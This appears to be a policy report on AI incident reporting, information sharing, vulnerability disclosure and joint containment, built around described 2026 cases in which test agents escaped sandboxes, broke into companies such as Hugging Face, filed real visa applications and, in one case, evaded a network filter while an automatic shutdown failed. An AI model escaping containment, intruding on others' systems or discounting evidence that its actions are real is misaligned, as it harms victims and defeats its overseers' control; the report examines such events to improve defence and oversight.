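| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
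| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share. California's "catastrophic risk" means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a break-in that exposes a few passwords falls far short of it.

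The EU's position is less clear because the Act's list of harms does not mention hacking, and the European Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches isn't binding. The Code sets a deadline for reporting such breaches, and it handles uncertainty better than the state laws do. Developers send a short first report, update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. A company therefore has no reason to finish its investigation before reporting.

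None of the four rules requires the developer to notify the victim. Other laws may require this if the agent took personal data, but most of the known breakouts did not expose any. Even if the Medicare break-in had met every definition in the table, the reports would have gone to the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, and the Australian government would still have depended on OpenAI's email.

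### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In early October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models, the White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. According to Hoefer, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, at its first formal meeting to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices the next day.

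The task force covers more than the agencies do, including jailbreaks, in which a person persuades a model to bypass its safeguards. But the demand for reports is not a law, and Fischer and Presta still found in late November that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Developers have other reasons to comply. In September, six large AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, and few of them would want to annoy the administration.

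A requirement to report incidents "immediately" needs a threshold for which incidents qualify. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents at frontier developers. Even 10,000 incidents over three months would mean about 110 reports a day. Michael's office could ask for an immediate call only when an agent has reached someone else's systems or may still be running, and accept a weekly summary of the rest.

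An older proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would have developers write a "national security case" explaining why a model is safe before releasing it. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, within 24 hours at the latest, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

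This would catch failures long before anyone is hurt. If OpenAI had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, the events of 26 May would have been reportable that week. But OpenAI was testing an unreleased prototype, and the proposal would require a case only before public release, so the requirement would need to cover internal testing too. Developers might also respond by making vaguer claims.

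### Three kinds of delay

A reporting deadline shortens only one part of the time between an event and a warning. The developer has to detect the event and understand it well enough to know whom it affects before it can report it. Hoefer makes a similar point about the false police tip, which involved at least three separate timelines.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Longest delay |
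|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents enter production systems on 11 July | OpenAI's alert on 19 July | 20 July | Detecting |
| Medicare portal | June | About a month before the notice | September | Detecting, then a month before reporting |
| Police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Detecting |

Reporting deadlines would have made almost no difference to Hugging Face once OpenAI understood the event. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, the day after the companies made the link. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, the Code by 25 July and California by 4 August. A duty to report the earlier warnings might have helped more, but OpenAI's staff had judged the agents' behaviour tolerable on 27 June, so they probably would not have reported it.

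California officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, but the state's attorney general investigated and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI did notify the EU, whose AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether the EU's AI Act required the notice.

A deadline would have made the most difference in the Medicare case. A duty to warn the Australian government within 72 hours of discovery would have gotten the warning there nearly four weeks earlier. OpenAI spent that time investigating before it reported. It could have sent a first notice that listed what was still unknown, then continued to investigate.

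Philadelphia's police complained that the false tip took roughly two months to detect and report. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed anything. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by about a week, but better monitoring of what the model sent to the outside world could have prevented most of it.

The visa applications fall somewhere in between. Anthropic itself reported them to the government, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. But the model filed one group in May and another in August. Either nobody noticed the first group, or whoever noticed it failed to prevent the second. If the department had heard about the problem in May, it could have blocked the test's traffic.

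### GovAI's remedies

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 from a research organisation, argues that the present rules do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety. The public learned of that summer's incidents from researchers, government testers, the victims and the companies' own announcements. The brief makes seven recommendations:

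1. Make developers report near-misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require a plan for fixing the failure, check that the developer carries it out, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

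The second recommendation is the easiest to defend, because the Hugging Face break-in, the visa applications and the police tip all came from tests. The fifth would save officials some work, such as the letter that 15 state attorneys general had to send OpenAI on 3 August asking it to preserve its records. They sent it two weeks after the company had made the link with Hugging Face.

Identifying the developer whose agents carried out an attack is harder. A developer could label the traffic that leaves its test environment so that a victim would know whom to contact. But OpenAI's agents attacked from an outside machine they had taken over, so the traffic reaching the victim would not have carried a label added at the company's own gateway. Developers would also need to keep searchable records of the servers and accounts their agents have used, and answer victims' questions about them.

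GovAI's recommendation to make near-miss reports mandatory could produce the flood of minor reports that the Frontier Model Forum worries about. It would work better if near misses required only a short form, with a full report only when the same weakness appears twice.

### Candour and liability

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Disclosure can therefore expose a company to legal action. The attorneys general based their letter to OpenAI on "facts already in the public record" and suggested that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August.

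This should not be blamed on OpenAI's openness, because Hugging Face had published its own evidence and silence would not have hidden the break-in for long. Liability probably discourages reporting most when only the developer knows about the incident, as with a near-miss or an agent that escaped but stayed inside the company's own network. A safe harbour would help most in these cases.

Aviation has long used confidential reporting to encourage candour about mistakes. A narrow safe harbour for AI incidents would stop a regulator from using the contents of a prompt report to penalise the company that sent it. The regulator could still act on evidence it found elsewhere, and victims could still sue for their losses. A company that hid an incident or reported it late would get no protection. Without limits like these, a company could gain immunity simply by reporting an incident.

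Companies can also reduce the conflict by separating the notice to victims from the analysis of causes. The notice describes what the agent did and what the victim can do about it, but not who at the developer made a mistake. If the company's lawyers approve a template before any incident, the duty officer can send the notice at night without waiting for them. The analysis can follow in its own report, which is the one a safe harbour would need to protect.

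### One reporting point or many

A large incident in 2027 could require reports to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, on top of voluntary notices to three US agencies and whatever process the White House task force sets up. Other industries already face overlapping reporting requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of a panel held by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how a utility may have to report one cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

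A single reporting point would save staff time when they are busiest and let one office see incidents across companies. But it would have the weaknesses of any central hub, and companies might be less candid if their reports went to officials who can fine them as well as those who help them respond.

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) proposes tying each reporting duty to a public purpose. Applied to AI incidents, this suggests which parts of reporting to merge. An agency that wants to warn other victims needs server names and account details within hours. A regulator deciding whether a company broke the law can wait for a fuller account. Researchers looking for patterns need the causes, which may take months to establish, but usually don't need the company's name.

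Governments could therefore all accept the same short initial form and keep their separate follow-up questions. The form would cover what the agent did, when, whether it is still running and whom the developer has already warned. That last item would remind the person filling it in to call the victim first.

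## Sharing technical information among rivals and defenders

A developer that has warned the victim and filed its required reports may still have information that would protect other organisations. Its rivals may be running the same faulty test software, or the agent's server may appear in another company's logs without that company knowing what it means.

*AI Security Priorities*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. Staff at Irregular helped write the agenda, but the firm would not say publicly whether its faulty test environment had affected more of its clients.

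### What to share, and how fast

| Information | Example | Who needs it | Useful within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack | The name of a server that the agents used | Possible victims, cloud providers, other developers | Hours |
| A failed safeguard | A prompt that makes a model ignore its rules | Developers whose models may have the same weakness | Days |
| A near-miss | An open internet connection in a supposedly sealed test | Anyone running similar tests | Weeks |
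| A fix | A corrected setting or a software update | Everyone who uses the faulty product | As soon as it works |

Signs of an attack, such as the names of the attacker's servers, lose their value fastest because an attacker can change servers in minutes. They are also the easiest to share because a recipient can search its logs for a server name without knowing who the victim was or what went wrong. A report of a near-miss is only useful with an explanation, so it can wait until engineers understand what happened.

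### Why companies hold back

Companies withhold technical information partly for commercial reasons. A useful account of a failed safeguard may reveal how the safeguard works, and a detailed account of a near-miss may show a rival what kind of model the company is training. News of a failure can also reach customers or investors. Lawyers worry that a plaintiff will later obtain whatever the company wrote to its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing group can itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

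Companies' fear that sharing technical warnings with rivals will violate antitrust law is mostly exaggerated. The law restricts agreements among competitors, but the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreeing with rivals to delay their next models would be much riskier than exchanging server names.

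The risk that shared information will teach attackers is harder to dismiss. A working jailbreak is as useful to a criminal as to a safety team, and each additional recipient could leak it. Companies can reduce this risk by sending the full prompt only to the few people who can fix the weakness, and a general description to everyone else.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to tell recipients how far they may pass something on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The current version, from 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber:

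| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label. Suppose Hugging Face had sent other companies the name of the mysterious server on 13 July and marked it AMBER. A developer could have shown the name to its own security staff. It could not have shown it to its cloud provider, which is a supplier and not a client, unless Hugging Face had added that permission. Organisers should check in advance for labels that block necessary sharing like this, since the cloud provider may be the only party able to identify the server's customer.

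The protocol depends on good faith and has no legal force of its own. It also restricts only who may see the information, not how they may use it. A developer could obey an AMBER label and still use a rival's report to make its own product more capable. Staff could unknowingly violate the label by pasting the report into an AI service that another company runs.

### Information-sharing centres

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects warnings from organisations in one sector, removes the sender's identifying details where necessary, and passes the warnings to its other members. US companies began setting them up after a presidential directive in 1998. There are now ISACs for banks, power companies and hospitals.

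These centres can warn hundreds of organisations with one message, but there is little good evidence on how many attacks they prevent. Most published figures are counts of members or alerts. Members also have a reason to read everyone else's warnings and contribute none of their own.

An information-sharing system with many members may still depend on a few of them. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the US government's automated system for exchanging threat data had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing.

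Funding is another weak point. The centre that serves US state and local governments continues to operate, but it has lost its federal money, as the Center for Internet Security's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) describes.

The US government has planned a comparable centre for AI, but it is not clearly operating yet. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for the centre, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the national cyber director's office. In February 2026, a CISA official described continuing talks and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

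The legal protection for sharing is also temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange threat indicators for a cybersecurity purpose. Congress has kept the act in force through short extensions, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that urges a long-term renewal. By mid-November the act was again close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

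Even while the act is in force, it covers AI incidents unevenly. The server name from the Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a threat indicator, but a report that a model had deceived its testers without attacking any computer system probably would not. A company's lawyers may therefore approve one message in minutes and hold another for weeks.

### CISA's AI playbook and what followed

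In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security, developed with companies and foreign governments through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Two tabletop exercises in 2024, with about 150 participants, helped shape it. The playbook contains checklists of what to send, such as the AI system affected, how the company noticed the problem and any signs of the incident that others could search for. CISA then checks the information, combines it with information from other sources and sends warnings to those who need them.

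This would have suited Hugging Face's situation on 13 July, when it had evidence of an attack but did not know whom to ask. CISA could have asked several developers about the attack without naming the victim.

There is little public evidence that companies have used the playbook in a real incident. CISA has archived the playbook's launch announcement with material that may no longer reflect current policy, though it hasn't necessarily withdrawn the playbook itself. The agency's role has also become less clear. It co-wrote the October 2026 practices, but Geller (2026) found CISA absent from the government's latest AI security project in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

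In July 2026, the White House announced another channel, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities and try not to duplicate each other's work. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the president had assigned the task to the Treasury, the national cyber director's office, the Defense Department and the NSA. The group deals with flaws that AI finds in other people's software and, as described, does not cover an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

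The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). Later in August, more than 100 companies called for "collective action" on cyber defence in a letter reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter followed several breaches involving advanced AI models, including the one at Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

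A security team could easily lose an hour deciding which of these channels to use. Before an incident, it should pick one for urgent warnings and check whether anyone answers it at night.

### The developers' agreement

The most relevant arrangement for rivals is the agreement that the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's six members took part in the first phase. They may share three kinds of information:

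- vulnerabilities in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as a group trying to steal a model or the technical signs of its attack
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including those related to weapons, hacking and autonomy.

Unlike the Traffic Light Protocol, the agreement restricts how recipients use what they learn. It permits nine uses, all related to safety or security. For instance, a company may use a rival's report to improve its safeguards or detect intruders, but not simply to build a better product. This restriction could be difficult to enforce because engineers who read the report can't forget it when they return to other work.

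The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies and helped produce practical resources against misuse. It gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members exchanged or how quickly anyone acted on them. It could publish totals and typical response times without revealing any company's secrets.

The agreement also fits control incidents imperfectly. Its incident response category covers preparing plans and countermeasures in advance. During a live incident, members could probably share a server name as threat detection, but a faulty test environment at an outside supplier is not clearly a vulnerability in a model or a threat to one. Hugging Face, which had the evidence in July, was not a member. The Forum wants to admit more developers and explore sharing with governments. It should also give victims a way to send it questions.

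### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software companies have a well-tested routine for handling dangerous knowledge. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it before telling everyone else:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker. If nobody answers, or the flaw affects many products, a neutral coordinator can step in.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and works out which versions have it.
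3. The two sides agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.
4. The maker writes and tests a fix. It may warn a few large customers or suppliers in confidence.
5. The maker releases the fix and tells users how urgent it is.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, ideally after most users have installed the fix.

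The deadline in the third step keeps the maker from putting off action on the report indefinitely. The delay before the last step matters because an attacker can look for the flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix, and AI makes this comparison faster.

A jailbreak complicates disclosure because the same prompt may work on several companies' models. Whoever finds it has to tell all of them at about the same time, or the first company's fix may alert attackers to the weakness in the other companies' models.

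### The PHP flaws

This routine came under strain in October 2026, when security researchers auditing PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws. They reported the flaws, and the PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word leaked before everyone could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

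Early warnings in such a disclosure both help and endanger users. If each organisation told in confidence had a 1% chance of leaking the news (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with ten organisations, about 39% with 50, and about 87% with 200. It therefore makes sense to warn a few large hosting companies that can each protect many websites, and to leave out organisations that can protect only themselves.

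Secrecy helps much less once the news is out, because attackers know where to look and most users haven't learned that they need to act. The maker should have a temporary protection ready before it warns the first outsider, so that it can publish the protection at once if the fix isn't finished. The BBC and Wikimedia could limit access because they had staff who heard the news and understood it, but a small shop with a PHP website probably had no such staff.

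SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but none of the feared mass exploitation as of 26 October. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Fast patching and restricted access may have worked, the flaws may have been hard to use at scale, or skilled attackers may have chosen a few valuable targets and avoided notice.

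### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a different problem when their unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, no single maker can release a fix. Users have to move to other algorithms, which can take years.

In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had made the discoveries separately, promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

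There is a good case for keeping the methods secret, since nobody can repair the affected systems immediately. Anthropic had been more open about an earlier discovery. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) explained attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Outsiders could study the details safely because no systems in production were at risk.

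The public announcement in December was clumsy. On 30 November, Anthropic published unrelated research on the algorithms meant to replace today's encryption. Two days later, the NSA warned of discoveries affecting cryptography already in use, but did not say whether it meant that research. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the warning alongside official assurances that there was no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up the confusion on 3 December by confirming that the two were separate. The companies did not clarify this until 5 December.

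People online speculated that widely used encryption had collapsed and that banks had days or weeks left. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the process messy and confusing. The NSA could have prevented much of this by saying on the first day that its warning had nothing to do with Anthropic's new papers. That statement would have told an attacker almost nothing.

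Withholding the methods also means most people must take the finding on trust. The British agency said the discovery was new and valid, which helps, although the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Outsiders can sometimes check an attack without learning how it works. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can test whether it recovers keys. A subtle improvement is much harder to check, even with a machine-checked proof, because experts must confirm that it proves the right statement.

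If the attack is complete enough to run, an independent cryptographer could set the companies a challenge and check their answer, though this would reveal the affected algorithm to at least one more person. A simpler first step would be for the companies to promise that, once the most important systems have moved off that algorithm, they will publish the dates on which they found and reported the attack. Outsiders could then judge the companies' claim that they reported it promptly.

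Secrecy is unlikely to last for years, since two companies made these discoveries separately within months. If three other teams each had an independent 10% chance of finding the same thing in any quarter, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, which better matches the risk.

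### The breakouts at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In each of a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, a model under test broke into real companies' systems. The incidents were similar enough to raise the question of whether a warning after the first could have prevented the rest.

| Developer | What it confirmed | When the news came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents during cybersecurity tests | 30 July to 9 September |
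| Meta | A break-in at another company during testing | August |
| Google | Break-ins at three companies during an outside laboratory's test | September |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

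Earlier sharing could have prevented a repeat only if someone had noticed one breakout before the next happened. Anthropic found its first three by reviewing old transcripts, so it had nothing to share at the time. Google took nearly two months to disclose its case, which dates it to about July or earlier, so Anthropic's public warning of 30 July may have come too late for Google as well.

The content of the warning would have mattered too. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in a package service, while Irregular's environment had a different fault. If OpenAI had shared only the flaw, a company using Irregular could have checked its own package service, found nothing wrong and carried on. Advice to try reaching the internet from inside sealed tests would have been more useful and would have revealed less about OpenAI's systems.

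Irregular was in the best position to prevent the problem from recurring, because it could have corrected the environment for every client at once. Developers could use their contracts to require a testing firm to tell all its clients within a day of finding a fault that might affect them, without naming the client whose test revealed it.

Even a company that knows about a problem may repeat it. Anthropic's model filed its second group of visa applications in August, after the company had publicly urged other laboratories to check their tests. The setup was different, but again a model acted on a real system when it was supposed to be practising.

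The public accounts do not give a full set of dates for when each developer and Irregular first noticed something, and they do not show who warned whom in private. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the Forum's agreement more than a year earlier, so they had a confidential channel. They may have used it and prevented breakouts that the public will never hear about, or they may have stayed silent until journalists or victims forced them to speak. The Forum could help outsiders find out which by publishing a short history of what members shared that summer, with the dates but without the technical details.

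### Vetted access for defenders

Sharing can also mean giving defenders access to a powerful model. Hugging Face's investigators lost time because commercial models blocked their requests, and other victims will have the same problem as developers restrict their strongest hacking tools. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would initially limit Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

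Vetting takes time that a victim doesn't have, so most of it should happen before an incident. A developer could check a company's identity, register a few named investigators and test their accounts. If a victim hasn't registered, a national cybersecurity agency or information-sharing centre could vouch for it by phone, and the developer could then give it access for a few days. A pilot that the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced with OpenAI in September is a step towards this kind of arrangement. It offers AI tools for cyber defence to state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, with help from the states' information-sharing centre.

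Attackers will try to use the access meant for defenders. Each organisation that gains access adds staff, contractors and passwords that an attacker could exploit. The intruders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly had help from someone connected with a contractor. An attacker could also break into a small company and then request emergency access in that company's name.

Developers can limit the damage from misuse by giving investigators only the capabilities they need. Hugging Face needed a model to decode traffic, explain malicious commands and list stolen credentials, not to write a new attack. Analysis can still help attackers, since an explanation of why a piece of malware failed can help its author repair it, but it is much less dangerous to provide than the ability to write new attacks. Downloadable models can already do some of this analysis for attackers, so refusing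 it to defenders achieves little. Access to the strongest hacking capabilities should require stricter checks, short time limits and human review of the logs.

The victim also takes a risk, because it would be sending stolen passwords and private data to an AI company whose own agent may turn out to be the intruder. If OpenAI's models had accepted Hugging Face's evidence in July, Hugging Face would have given it to the company responsible without either of them knowing. An AI company that grants emergency access should therefore promise not to train on the data or keep it longer than the investigation requires. The victim should also keep an untouched copy of the evidence on its own machines.

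## Containing an incident together

A warning helps only if the people who receive it can act on it, and no single organisation controls all the means of containing an incident.

### Who controls each action

| Action | Who controls it | What it stops | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model or feature | Developer for the model, deployer for the feature | New actions through that service | Customers who depend on it lose it too |
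| Stop training or testing | Developer | The runs that produce the behaviour | Lost work; deleting a run can destroy evidence |
| Revoke credentials | Owner of each account | Use of that account | Legitimate programs that share the password fail |
| Isolate a machine or network | Whoever runs it | Traffic in and out | Other services on the same network go down |
| Cut computing power | Cloud provider or owner of the machines | Anything running there, even if the developer has lost control | Other customers may lose work |
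| Switch a service to manual control | The organisation that runs the service | The AI's influence over that service | Slower work, which needs trained staff |

A developer can also restrict a model without shutting it down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. Such restrictions would be a useful stopgap for a model that hospitals rely on, but they wouldn't contain it. If one run in ten had attempted a break-in before a 100-fold reduction, 10,000 runs would still include about ten attempts afterward.

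Governments control few of these actions directly, and their power to order them is often unclear. In Open Forum, Grundy and Sadler note that Australia's critical-infrastructure law does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk. They want the government to bring high-end computing providers under the law's emergency arrangements.

### The order of action

For an agent that is still running, a reasonable order is:

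1. Each owner cuts the agent's access to its own systems. Duty staff do this on standing permission, without waiting for a joint call.
2. The developer freezes the agent's runs and saves their memory and logs. Freezing a run stops it as well as deleting it would, and keeps the evidence.
3. Cloud providers isolate any outside machines the agent has taken over, because programs it left there may keep working after the agent has stopped.
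4. Organisations that use the same model for essential work switch to manual control. The developer then suspends the model for them, if the fault could affect them.
5. Someone checks from outside that the agent has really stopped.
6. Responders replace the remaining credentials, repair the damage and restart in stages.

The first three steps can happen at the same time. If an agent holds several passwords, cancelling one may prompt it to switch to another, so the owners may prefer to cancel them all at an agreed moment. Waiting makes sense only for a few minutes, because the agent can collect more passwords in the meantime.

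The fifth step is necessary because shutdowns can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. OpenAI's rule for the most severe alerts, announced a month earlier, allows 30 minutes.

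Whoever acknowledges an alert should have to confirm that the run has ended. The network team also needs its own way to cut the run off, one that doesn't depend on the same software. OpenAI wants to eventually make shutdowns fully automatic in severe cases, and these would need a manual backup too.

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found, a year before these events, that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures and regularly practise their escalation procedures. It also recommends that governments agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and help track computing resources.

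Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The Hugging Face incident was a mild version of this. The agents had a base on an outside machine by 9 July, ten days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs.

### Conflicts to settle first

Responders can usually contain an incident quickly and still keep the evidence by disconnecting a server, then copying it before wiping it. This is harder when the server also runs something people need, such as a hospital's booking system. The hospital may have to restore the system before anyone has finished copying the server, and the hospital should make that decision because it is responsible for the patients.

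One responder's fix can also break another's service. In July, the agents' outside base was an application belonging to one of Modal's customers, so shutting it down would also have stopped that customer's work. Responders could agree that anyone about to cut off a shared system will first warn those who depend on it, but will act without waiting if the agent is still doing harm.

Responders are most likely to neglect the decision about when to restart. After the outage in early July, OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding how the agents had been working together, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. In September it set stricter conditions. According to TechSpot, work would resume only after OpenAI had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the controls. OpenAI would also start a fresh training run instead of resuming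 training of the model that had escaped.

OpenAI set those conditions and decides whether it has met them. In a joint response, affected parties should also confirm that they have closed the agent's routes into their systems, and someone who didn't build the fix should try to break it. If every responder had a veto, a competitor could use it to keep a rival's model offline. It would be safer to limit the veto to organisations that a restart could endanger, and to have a neutral reviewer rule on any objection within a fixed time.

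### When the weights are public or stolen

Most of these measures require access to the machine running the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible because it had never released them. A developer can't suspend a stolen copy, and if the weights are public, there may be thousands of copies.

Suspending the developer's own service might make things worse, since the thief's copy of the model would keep running while defenders lost access to theirs. The developer can do more good by testing its own copy to find out what the thief could do, then telling likely targets which weaknesses to fix.

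Hosting sites can remove copies of the weights, and cloud providers can look for customers who are running them. These steps work best against very large models, which need expensive hardware, and early on, when there are few copies. They do little against a thief who owns suitable machines, and responders can never be certain that they have found the last copy. Protecting potential victims therefore becomes the first step.

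A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but it can't make anyone install it, and people who want to misuse the old version will keep it. The last dependable chance to contain such a model is therefore before its release. Responders will probably face this problem more often, since OpenAI expects open models to increasingly approach today's frontier.

### The Conficker Working Group

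Competing companies have contained a threat together before. In November 2008, a worm named Conficker began copying itself between Windows computers. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network that one person can control remotely. Most estimates of its size were above five million computers, and one was as high as 15 million.

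According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, all computers infected with the Conficker worm generated the same list of 250 internet domains, which changed daily, and tried to contact them. The worm's author could send new instructions by registering just one of the domains. But researchers had worked out how the worm generated its lists, so they could predict the domains and register them first.

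An earlier attempt at this had failed. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye, working with Microsoft, VeriSign and others, registered the domains of a spam botnet called Srizbi, but FireEye could not keep paying for them, and the criminals regained control after about two weeks.

The Conficker group removed most of that cost. In January 2009, Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that ran the .biz registry, to block the worm's domains. Neustar asked ICANN, which coordinates internet names worldwide, to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. Three companies (Neustar, VeriSign and Afilias) managed all five domain endings that the first version of the worm used. The second version added three more endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the worm's .cn domains.

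Rivals also had to trust one another with data about the infected computers, which some of them could have used to sell clean-up services. They stored the data at Georgia Tech because the university was neutral. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domains a day from 1 April, under 116 endings. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help. ICANN had never tried to coordinate them all in an emergency and had to use whatever contacts it could find. Some registries wanted a court order before blocking a domain that someone already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Nearly all of them cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every domain.

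This strategy left almost no room for error. At 250 domains a day, even 99.9% accuracy would mean missing one every four days, and the author needed only one. In March the group missed two domains, or three according to another passage of the review. Nearly a million computers upgraded to the new version that spring.

That version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, which domain blocking could not prevent. In April the author used this route to install fake antivirus software.

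The group's own work sometimes affected bystanders. One of the domains on the worm's list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from infected machines might have overwhelmed its website. The airline redirected the domain to the group's servers in time. Members also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake, but restored them quickly.

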